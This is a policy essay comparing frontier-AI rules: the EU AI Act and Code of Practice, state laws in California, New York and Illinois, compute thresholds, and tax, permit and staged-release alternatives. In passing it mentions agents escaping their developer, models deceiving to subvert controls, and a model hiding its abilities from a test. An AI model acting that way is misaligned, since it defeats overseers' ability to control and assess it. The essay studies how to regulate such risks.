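Limiting a model to vetted users can preserve benefits that a ban would lose. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, after reports that the model could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. A ban would have kept the model from attackers, but also from the people who repair the software. None of the three states requires vetted access, however. Their laws require large developers to explain how they will reduce catastrophic risks, but let them choose the method.

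### The duties in the EU's AI Act

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, determine which general-purpose models carry the heavier duties. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can try to rebut this by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

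Articles 53 and 54 apply more widely. They require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. CSIS puts the threshold for these duties at 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the computation that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

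Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. A developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Legislators left most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that does not sign the code can show that it complies by other adequate means, so it can in effect make its own necessity argument that a cheaper method works as well.

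Signatories to the Code agree to have outsiders evaluate their models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. Industry representatives said that even with these exceptions, this went further than the act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the Code's work on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

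Article 101 backs these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can ultimately restrict or recall a model. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

### The state laws

The American statutes closely resemble each other. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act close to California's law, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, according to Mondaq's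 *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and California and Illinois expressly count the developer's later fine-tuning toward that total. Any developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

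| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Harm the law is aimed at | Systemic risk, without a casualty figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California | Same as California |
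| Normal deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Evaluation of the model, with exceptions | Developer discloses whether it used any | Developer discloses whether it used any | Annual audit of compliance |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
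| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Besides setting casualty and damage figures, the American definition of catastrophic risk requires that the harm come from a single incident and that the model contribute in one of three ways. The model can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A slow series of frauds that cost the public billions would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would be large enough.

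The safety framework is the main duty, and its content depends heavily on the company. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it guards unreleased weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But the law does not set a maximum level of risk or the thresholds themselves, and the burden is light partly because the law requires so little protection. A careful company that promises a great deal could therefore face more legal exposure than a careless one that promises little.

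The incident reporting rules in California and Illinois omit events that a law meant to gather evidence should cover. Both states treat theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign spy stole a company's most dangerous model, the company could have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until someone was hurt. Deception by a model counts without an injury, but only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Ziosi and others write in a Carnegie report that California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reporting thefts and near misses would add little to a developer's burden.

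The deadlines also matter because they start only when a company discovers an incident. If a company took two weeks to notice one, as Sanders and Casar say OpenAI did with its escaped agents, its report could arrive 29 days after the event under California's 15-day deadline, compared with about 17 days under the 72-hour rule. Developers in all three states have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

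### Audits and fines

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies say. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor sees the published documents unredacted and must report any material departures from the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the delayed start for both the framework and the audits.

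These audits check whether a company has met its obligations and followed its procedures, so a developer could pass one with a dangerous model. The EU Code's outside evaluators test the model itself, which is probably a more useful check on safety. New York is creating some capacity for such testing at a new center at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the center will evaluate advanced systems and help the state review companies' frameworks.

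The Illinois audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, but the duty would not reach those companies. Startups could have a stronger objection if states kept adding requirements and lowering the revenue threshold. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab saw the Illinois duties as modest and as a foundation for stronger rules.

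The fines also suggest that the burden is small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The civil penalty sections in California and Illinois cover only large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no such fine. These laws depend on companies caring about their reputation or fearing stricter laws later. Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has set up a dedicated office and an enforcement unit under its attorney general.

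States can reduce the burden further by accepting each other's paperwork. California lets a developer satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following a designated federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent, and Illinois has a broader version. Because the states use the same thresholds, a developer can write much of its documentation once. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* treats the state laws as a single compliance regime moving toward the EU's. The state laws resemble the EU's more in their duties than in their scope, since the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm.

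### What compute thresholds catch and miss

A rule aimed at dangerous models needs a way to identify them, and the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to danger. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10^26 operations. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

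If ten of those models were at the frontier in each year, the share of covered models at the frontier would fall from a third to less than a twentieth. Maldonado sees this as a burden on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. Regulators would also have less time for the few models that do.

Even the number of developers currently covered is uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen more above 10^25. CSIS concluded that the revenue and compute tests together would cover just those two companies, but New York expects Anthropic to register as well. Outsiders have to estimate how much compute a company used, and their estimates may miss recent models.

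The threshold also misses capable models. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), or prune a large model so that it takes less computation to run, and keep much of the larger model's ability. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed to train a capable model. To address this, New York's original act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computation to make, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. CSIS suggests that legislators saw that a rule naming only distillation would miss small, dangerous models produced by other techniques.

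Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make o1 reason at length before answering, and the model did better the more computation it used while answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold for training computation. Such a threshold does not count the computation a model uses after training, which may add just as much to the danger.

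Even measuring how much computation a training run used can be hard. Suppose a run needs 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but crashes and has to repeat 3 × 10^25 of that work. The developer crosses the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, only if the repeated work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for failed experiments, synthetic training data and models that keep learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

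A badly fitting threshold matters more when the duty attached to it is heavier. Under SB 53, the smallest frontier developers need only report incidents and publish basic information such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Including a harmless model at that level adds little burden, while missing a dangerous one could do great harm. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for simple reporting and require more evidence of danger before imposing expensive tests. However, California's second filter is revenue, which shows that a company can afford the heavier duties but not how dangerous its models are.

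The EU's scheme is more flexible, because developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models, but it still starts with a fixed compute threshold. The law professor Martin Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based, partly because the act sorts systems into categories in advance and does not properly weigh their risks against their benefits. The compute presumption seems open to a similar criticism, since it makes developers prove a model harmless before anyone has shown that it is dangerous. The right of rebuttal answers much of this criticism for the covered models, provided that the Commission gives developers' arguments real consideration. It does not protect the public if a dangerous model below the threshold goes unnoticed.

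Maldonado would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it over time. This would fit the aim better but be harder to apply. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A developer can estimate its computation before training, but may not know what a model can do until afterward.

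### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by applying the law to companies based on their characteristics. They suggest using total annual spending on AI research and development, or on computation. Once a developer's spending crossed a threshold, duties could apply to all its activities, without anyone having to decide whether each new model was covered. They compare this with the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly.

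This would solve the o1-mini problem. OpenAI would be covered however it trained its next model, and regulators could ask about the computation it used both to train models and to answer questions. They could also address matters that no single model's properties reveal, such as how the company protects new algorithms or detects an employee who sabotages its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main purpose of frontier regulation, for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand risks before they become obvious. The largest developers are likely to encounter new dangers first, so it makes sense to gather evidence from them.

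The simplest objection is that a small company can build something dangerous. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. He was criticizing a threshold based on a model's size and cost, but his point applies at least as strongly to one based on a company's spending. According to the findings in SB 53, smaller companies or models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks one day and require further legislation. An entity-based law would not cover a biology model that a small firm trained cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan set narrow systems aside and leave some room for rules on models and uses, so their proposal needs to be supplemented for such cases.

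A spending test can also cover too many of a large company's products. If the same duties applied to every product, a developer might have to assess the catastrophic risk of a program that sorts photographs. The law could avoid this by covering the company but requiring costly tests only for its most capable systems. A regulator would again have to identify dangerous models, but could do so case by case with access to the company's own evidence.

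Developers can also manipulate spending figures. A developer might move research to an affiliate, receive computing power from an investor at an artificial price, or describe research as product work. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

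California's rule uses a model's training computation to identify frontier developers and company revenue to determine which of them must publish a framework. It keeps the familiar weakness of compute thresholds. Basing the framework duty on a developer's spending, with a separate power to designate dangerous models from smaller developers, would fit the rule's aim better and spare most companies.

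### A method for choosing tests

Once a regulator has decided whom to regulate, it has to decide what to require of them. Mougan and colleagues try to make that choice systematic for one duty, evaluating a model for systemic risk. Their method comes out of workshops that the EU's AI Office held on applying proportionality in practice.

A test is suitable if it gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk. Under the four proposed criteria, it should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, concern the particular risk in question, and follow sound measurement practice. A quiz that every recent model answers perfectly would fail the second criterion because it can no longer distinguish between them. How well a test must meet each criterion must be judged case by case.

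The necessity step then requires comparing how much information each test provides with the burden it imposes. The burden includes the work of designing the test, the computing power and staff time to run it, and any intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. A test meets this requirement if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The tests that meet it lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where a regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden.

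Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model can attack software and requires at least 25 points of information.

| Test | Information | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old quiz that all models pass | 10 | 1 | Unsuitable |
| Guided test, 50 tasks | 30 | 2 | On the frontier |
| Guided test, 1,000 tasks | 40 | 12 | Not necessary |
| Realistic test, short run | 55 | 10 | On the frontier |
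| Realistic test, long run | 70 | 30 | On the frontier |
| Broad test, full run | 85 | 60 | On the frontier |

The guided test with 1,000 tasks fails the necessity requirement because a short realistic run gives the regulator more information and costs less. The guided test with 50 tasks meets the requirement. Whether a benchmark is necessary therefore depends on how a developer runs it.

The regulator then chooses among the remaining options by balancing information against burden. In the example, moving from the short realistic run to the long one adds 15 points of information and 20 units of burden. Gaining another 15 points adds 30 units. A regulator might accept those 30 units for a model that had shown alarming abilities but not for one that hadn't. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size and whether it had caused its own difficulties. On that reasoning, a company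 that scheduled a launch for the following week could not object to thorough testing because it would take a month.

The three cyber tests in the case study, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym, all contribute points to the frontier, meaning that each is the least burdensome of the three at some level of information. BountyBench covers a wider range of tasks across an attack than HonestCyberEval, so it can separate models that fail at different stages. CyberGym adds many more examples of the same task, which makes its results statistically stronger.

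Their tiered procedure can stop after the cheap, heavily guided test if the model clearly fails, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown where to look is unlikely to manage it in the real world. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the regulator moves to more realistic tests and continues until it is confident enough in its risk estimate. With the invented figures above, giving ten models the short realistic test would cost 100 units. If all ten took the cheap guided test first and only three needed the realistic one, the total would be 50. The saving depends on the cheap test being able to rule out danger, which it might not do if a model hid its abilities.

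Mougan and colleagues rank the three tests in words, without measuring burden or effectiveness numerically, and describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge. One test can be more realistic and another more reliable, so a regulator may be unable to say which provides more information. If the difference in information is negligible, only the less burdensome test is necessary, but deciding what is negligible takes judgment. The rule to continue until confidence is adequate also requires judgment about how much confidence is enough.

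The method is still useful because a regulator using it must explain why a cheaper test would not be enough. Developers who wanted lighter duties would have to name a specific alternative and show what it could detect. But the method only compares tests with each other. It cannot show that testing is an adequate substitute for a cap, because even an excellent test reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result.

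### Models that stay inside the company

A developer could avoid some duties by not releasing its model. It might use a very capable system for years to write software or design better models without selling access to it. This is a serious objection to targeted duties because some of the dangers that motivate a development cap arise before release.

The text of the EU's AI Act gives the objection good support. Article 2 applies the act to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model an American laboratory kept on its own servers for research would seem to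 fall outside the act.

The contrary reading relies on the limits in that same recital. If internal use is exempt only when it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights, other internal uses may be covered. A company might, for example, depend on an unreleased model to run a service it sells in Europe, or use one to screen job applicants. Supporters can also cite Article 52, which requires a developer to give notice once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, possibly before training ends. On this view, the act already expects oversight to begin before release.

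This reading is plausible for a model that supports a service in the EU. It is less plausible for a model that only helps researchers build its successor, even though that may be the more dangerous use. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot create a duty that the article leaves out. The early notice in Article 52 may also concern only models that the developer intends to sell. If legislators want to cover purely internal models, they would do better to say so in an article than to rely on a court to stretch the meaning of "market".

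The state laws have less of this problem. In California, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. Illinois has a similar rule, and New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

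These summaries are due every three months, which is a long time if a model is helping to build its replacement, and they cover only what the company chose to assess. California and Illinois also exempt them from public-records laws, so outside researchers cannot check them. A company must publish a transparency report on a particular model only when it deploys that model. The Carnegie report lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address. A narrow first step would be to require a company to send the state a short notice before it first uses a new frontier model in its own AI research, which would remain lawful.

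## The case for taxes, permits, liability and insurance

A testing duty requires a developer to take a specific step, whereas a tax, a permit price or the prospect of a lawsuit makes risk expensive and lets the developer choose how to respond. One company might delay a release, another might spend more on security, and a third might decide that the model is worth the charge.

Supporters see this freedom as a reason to prefer prices at the necessity step. It can also save money. Suppose two developers each create 20 units of risk, and a government wants to remove half of the total. Removing a unit costs the first developer $1 million and the second $5 million. Requiring each to remove ten units would cost them $60 million in total. Under a charge of $3 million a unit, the first would remove all 20 of its units for $20 million, and the second would remove none and pay the charge. Tradable permits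 work similarly. Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, explains that both instruments leave the decisions to the polluters and shift the work to those who can do it most cheaply.

Economists usually leave the charge out of the cost because it only transfers money, but a court might count it. In the example, the second company pays $60 million in charges, so the two developers together spend $80 million, compared with $60 million under the uniform rule. If the court asks which measure burdens developers less, it could favor the uniform rule, unless the government returns the revenue or gives permits away.

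### Prices and quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman made the standard comparison between regulating by price and regulating by quantity. With perfect information the choice would not matter, because every quantity has a price that produces it. But the regulator usually knows less than the firm about what compliance will cost. If it fixes the quantity of risk reduction, compliance may cost more or less than expected. If it fixes a price instead, the level of protection varies, because the developer does less when safety is expensive and more when it is cheap.

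Three numbers determine which is better. The variance s² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of an extra unit of safety. The slope c measures how quickly that cost rises as the developer does more. The slope b, written as a positive number, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as people become safer. The advantage of a price over a quantity is then

s²(c − b) / (2c²)

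The formula is a saving minus a loss. If an extra unit of safety costs e more than expected, a developer facing a price reduces its safety work by e/c. This flexibility saves s²/(2c) on average. But protection now varies, and falling one unit short does more harm than one unit extra does good, which costs society bs²/(2c²) on average. With s² = 1, the formula gives these results:

| | c = 4, b = 1 | c = 1, b = 4 |
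|---|---|---|
| Change in safety work if a unit costs 1 more or less than expected | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average saving in cost | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Average loss from varying protection | 0.031 | 2 |
| Advantage of a price | 0.094 | −1.5 |

In the first column, each extra unit of safety soon becomes much more expensive, so a surprise about cost barely changes what the developer does, and a price is slightly better. In the second column, the developer reacts four times as strongly and the public is much more sensitive to the result, so a quantity limit is far better. Weitzman noticed that prices can be disastrous in more cases than quantities can. The loss from using a price grows without limit as b rises or c approaches zero, while a price has a very large advantage only in a narrow set of cases.

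### Dangers with a threshold

A catastrophic threshold makes b large. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government should order that number, because offering airlines a price per flight, though efficient, might attract too few planes. Frontier AI might have a similar threshold. Suppose ten units of training computation are harmless and an eleventh produces a system that nobody can control. Reducing computation from eleven units to ten is then enormously valuable, but a further reduction to nine is worth nothing. A tax intended to hold developers at ten might let them reach twelve if chips became cheaper than the regulator expected.

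This argument requires some idea of where the threshold is. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 100 units, each unit adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The expected value of removing a unit is then the same at any quantity, so b is zero and a price is better under the formula. But if the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the correct price is $1 trillion a unit. No developer would pay that, so the tax would in effect be a ban. People as worried as Scher and colleagues therefore have little reason to care which instrument a government uses, as long as any price it sets is high enough.

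For less extreme dangers, the choice depends on how harm builds up. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains why most of the literature prefers a tax on carbon dioxide. Damage depends on the total amount in the atmosphere, and five or ten years of emissions add little to it, so each ton emitted in that period does about the same harm. AI-assisted fraud might be similar, with each additional use adding a little damage, while a single model that escapes its developer is closer to the example of the rescue flights.

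Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman compared a quantity limit only with a tax at a single fixed rate, when a government can set a rate that rises with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will weigh that harm against its own costs, so the regulator does not need to know those costs. If the harm is uncertain, the tax should equal the expected harm. A quantity limit is itself an extreme tax schedule, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate above it, and is unlikely to be the best schedule available.

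This is a good reply when a regulator can estimate the schedule. Weitzman had considered such schedules and thought them too complicated to write and keep up to date. They are also harder to use when several firms contribute to the same danger, because the correct rate for each depends on what the others do. Kaplow and Shavell admit that firms would learn their exact rate only after the government added up every firm's activity at the end of the period. That delay might be acceptable for a week of sulfur emissions, but it would be too late if the total had crossed a catastrophic threshold.

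AI may also violate the assumption in Weitzman's simple formula that what makes safety expensive is unrelated to what makes it valuable. Kaplow and Shavell find this assumption reasonable for pollution, since the way a chemical affects the body has little to do with the price of a filter. But a more capable AI model may be both harder to control and more dangerous. A fixed price would then lead its developer to do less safety work just when the public needed more. Weitzman's correction subtracts from the price's advantage the covariance between the marginal cost and the marginal benefit of safety, divided by c. With c = 4, b = 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the advantage of 0.09 becomes a disadvantage of 0.03. Kaplow and Shavell would answer that a suitably adjusted tax schedule could still do better than a limit, though setting it would require even more information.

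Pricing also requires something measurable. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where inspectors could hardly record how much pollution seeps into the ground but could easily check whether the owner had installed the required equipment. Nobody can measure the risk an AI model creates. An inspector can check whether the developer has secured the model's weights, which favors imposing a duty to secure them. An inspector can also count the operations in a training run, which is why many proposals for pricing AI start with computation.

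### Permits for training

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph proposes a market in permits to train models. A regulator would use computation and signs of capability to decide which training runs were high-stakes, and would cap the total computation available for them in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for their runs. The number of permits required would depend on a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations, so a company with stronger safeguards would need fewer for the same run.

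In a hypothetical example, permits for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million at a multiplier of one. A careful developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million, and a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million. The careless developer would save money by matching the other's safeguards if doing so cost less than $150 million. This incentive is the proposal's main advantage over a plain cap on computation, which gives a developer under the limit no reason to become safer.

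The multiplier also loosens the cap. If the government issued permits for 10^27 FLOP and every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, together they could train with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be acceptable if their safeguards halved the risk, but the scheme would then depend on the evaluators' judgment, and Christoph hoped to avoid that dependence by regulating a physical quantity. The evaluators would also have to set the multiplier before the model was trained, when they could examine the company's security and earlier models but not the new model's abilities.

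Trading permits could also concentrate computation in a single model. Ten developers with permits for 10^26 FLOP each could train ten models of that size. If one of them bought all the permits, it could train a single model with 10^27 FLOP. The total would be the same, but the largest model would use ten times as much computation. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and ten medium-sized runs are a poor substitute for one very large run. Allowing companies to save permits from year to year would have a similar effect. In Weitzman's two-period model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than permits that firms can save and borrow. A separate ceiling on any single run would prevent this concentration, but it would also restore part of the blunt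 cap.

Christoph would enforce the scheme with random audits and escalating penalties. If audits caught one violation in ten and a company could save $100 million by cheating, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. He concedes that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds, that monitoring could become a tool of surveillance, and that computation is not the same as harm. Europe's carbon market, which he takes as his model, began in 2005 with too many permits, and their price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47 percent. A climate policy can recover from a few bad years, but a policy against an irreversible catastrophe might not.

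At the suitability step, permits do well if the aim is to slow the growth of training, but less well if it is to prevent misuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that training computation does not reflect how people distribute and use a model, and it recommends using computation at most as a cheap first filter for finding developers who need closer attention. At the necessity step, tradable permits are a strong alternative to a plain cap on total computation, because they keep the same total and let developers divide it at lower cost. A government that feared one very large model could still justify a limit on each training run.

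Permits could also apply earlier, to the hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses a plan by Larsen and others for countries to cap their total production of robots and computing capacity, auction permits for it, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. A company would have to pay before it built anything, so the charge would be harder to evade than a later tax. But a data center that runs hospital software would need the same permit as one that trains a dangerous model.

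### Cap-and-trade for running models

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose capping the power that AI companies use for inference, the computation that produces a model's answers. They leave training uncapped because they think a limit on it would be harsh and would damage research. Their main aims are to save energy and help academics and small companies compete. They also expect some safety benefit because control of advanced AI would be less concentrated in a few companies, but a company's allowances would not depend on how dangerous its models are.

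A public body would give each company i a number of free allowances according to the formula

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the computation the company uses, B is a benchmark for the power needed per unit of computation, and C_i is an adjustment that could, for example, reward clean electricity or penalize past violations. A company that performs 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of 0.9 and an adjustment of 1, receives 90 allowances. If its machines need only 0.8 units of power per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell ten. A competitor with the same allocation whose machines need one unit of power per unit of computation would have to buy ten allowances or cut its computation to 90 units.

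Bornstein and Bedi also prove that a company under this system uses less computation. In their model, the company balances better performance against the cost of computation, which is a per unit. Without the system, it uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units, where k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. With an allowance price of b per unit (not the b in Weitzman's formula), it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) units. If k = 1, an allowance price equal to 44 percent of the original cost reduces computation by about 17 percent, and halving computation requires an allowance price three times the original cost.

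The proof covers a single year in which each company's allowances are fixed. But the formula bases allowances on how much computation a company uses, so a company that expands now could receive more later. Free allocation of this kind discourages companies from moving abroad, but it also weakens the cap on the total.

The scheme is a suitable way to save electricity and much milder than a limit on data centers. As a way to prevent catastrophe, it barely passes the suitability step and might fail it. A developer without enough allowances to serve its customers could use its chips to train a stronger model instead, since training needs no allowance. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent rule would do the opposite, pushing computation from development towards customers.

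### Taxes

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people who bear its costs, and to pay for regulators. They also point to practical advantages. Companies already file tax returns, and governments already audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation with a simple majority, while most other bills need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

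Recent American proposals mostly serve the second and third purposes. Senator Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to the electricity that data centers use. None of these would give a developer much reason to make its model safer, although the revenue could pay for people to check whether models are safe.

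Faivre and Cen call taxation a blunt instrument because it changes behavior strongly and can easily target the wrong thing. Its effects depend on what the government taxes.

| What the government taxes | What the tax encourages | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More efficient training and use | Treats harmless and dangerous models alike |
| Reserved power capacity | Steadier demand on the grid | Has little to do with what a model can do |
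| Each call to a model | Fewer and longer calls | Favors larger models |
| Training runs, at a rate that rises with size | Smaller models | Misses danger that arises after training |
| Company profits or stock | Little change in behavior | Works only through what the revenue pays for |

The tax on calls shows how a badly chosen tax base can make things worse. Brian Slesinsky proposed it to discourage people from letting models run in loops without supervision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a fixed charge per call would lead companies to get as much as possible out of each call, by replacing small models that call themselves repeatedly with the most powerful single model they could train. He considers that more dangerous. He would instead tax training runs, at a rate that rises faster than their size.

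Under a tax proportional to the square of the computation, for example, a company would pay 100 for a run of ten units but a total of 50 for two runs of five. This comes close to the rising schedule that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. The tax would also give companies a reason to describe one large run as two smaller ones, so auditors would have to decide what counts as a run. Mowshowitz sees further problems with enforcing AI taxes, because a company's use of its own models is hard to observe, tax havens could attract developers, and a tax authority acts far too slowly to stop a model that is already out of control.

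The size of the tax matters as much as its base. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed charge of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centers and estimate that OpenAI uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a day to answer queries. For that electricity, OpenAI would pay about $44,000 a day, or $16 million a year. That could pay for a small regulator, but it would hardly affect what OpenAI decides to build, so the charge would not count as an alternative to a cap or a duty. Faivre and Cen themselves see taxes as a complement to other rules and doubt that taxes suit harms to rights, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

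### Limited release, then a decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why even a well-designed tax might fail for AI. In the model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it first on a limited number of users. Using the system may harm other people. Neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much, but the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

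Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is worth $10 to each of a million users, and the developer can charge them that much. The regulator thinks the harm to others is equally likely to be $2 or $28 per user, which averages $15. The developer thinks the $28 case has only a 12 percent chance, so it expects about $5 of harm per user. If the government taxes the actual damage after release, the developer expects to collect $10 per user and pay about $5 in tax, so it releases the model. The regulator expects society to lose $5 per user as a result.

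The regulator could instead collect $15 a user in advance, based on its own estimate. That would stop an immediate full release. But the developer would still decide how many people to include in a trial, and an optimistic developer would include too many because it expects good results. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs. Since more pessimistic developers would pay less, every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

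Under the best policy in the model, the regulator first caps the number of users, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the example, a trial with 10,000 users has an expected cost of $50,000. If the trial reveals the true level of harm, the regulator approves the model only in the good case, where society gains $8 a user. The expected gain from that later decision is half of $8 million, or $4 million. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. If it already considers the expected harm low enough, it skips the trial and allows full release immediately.

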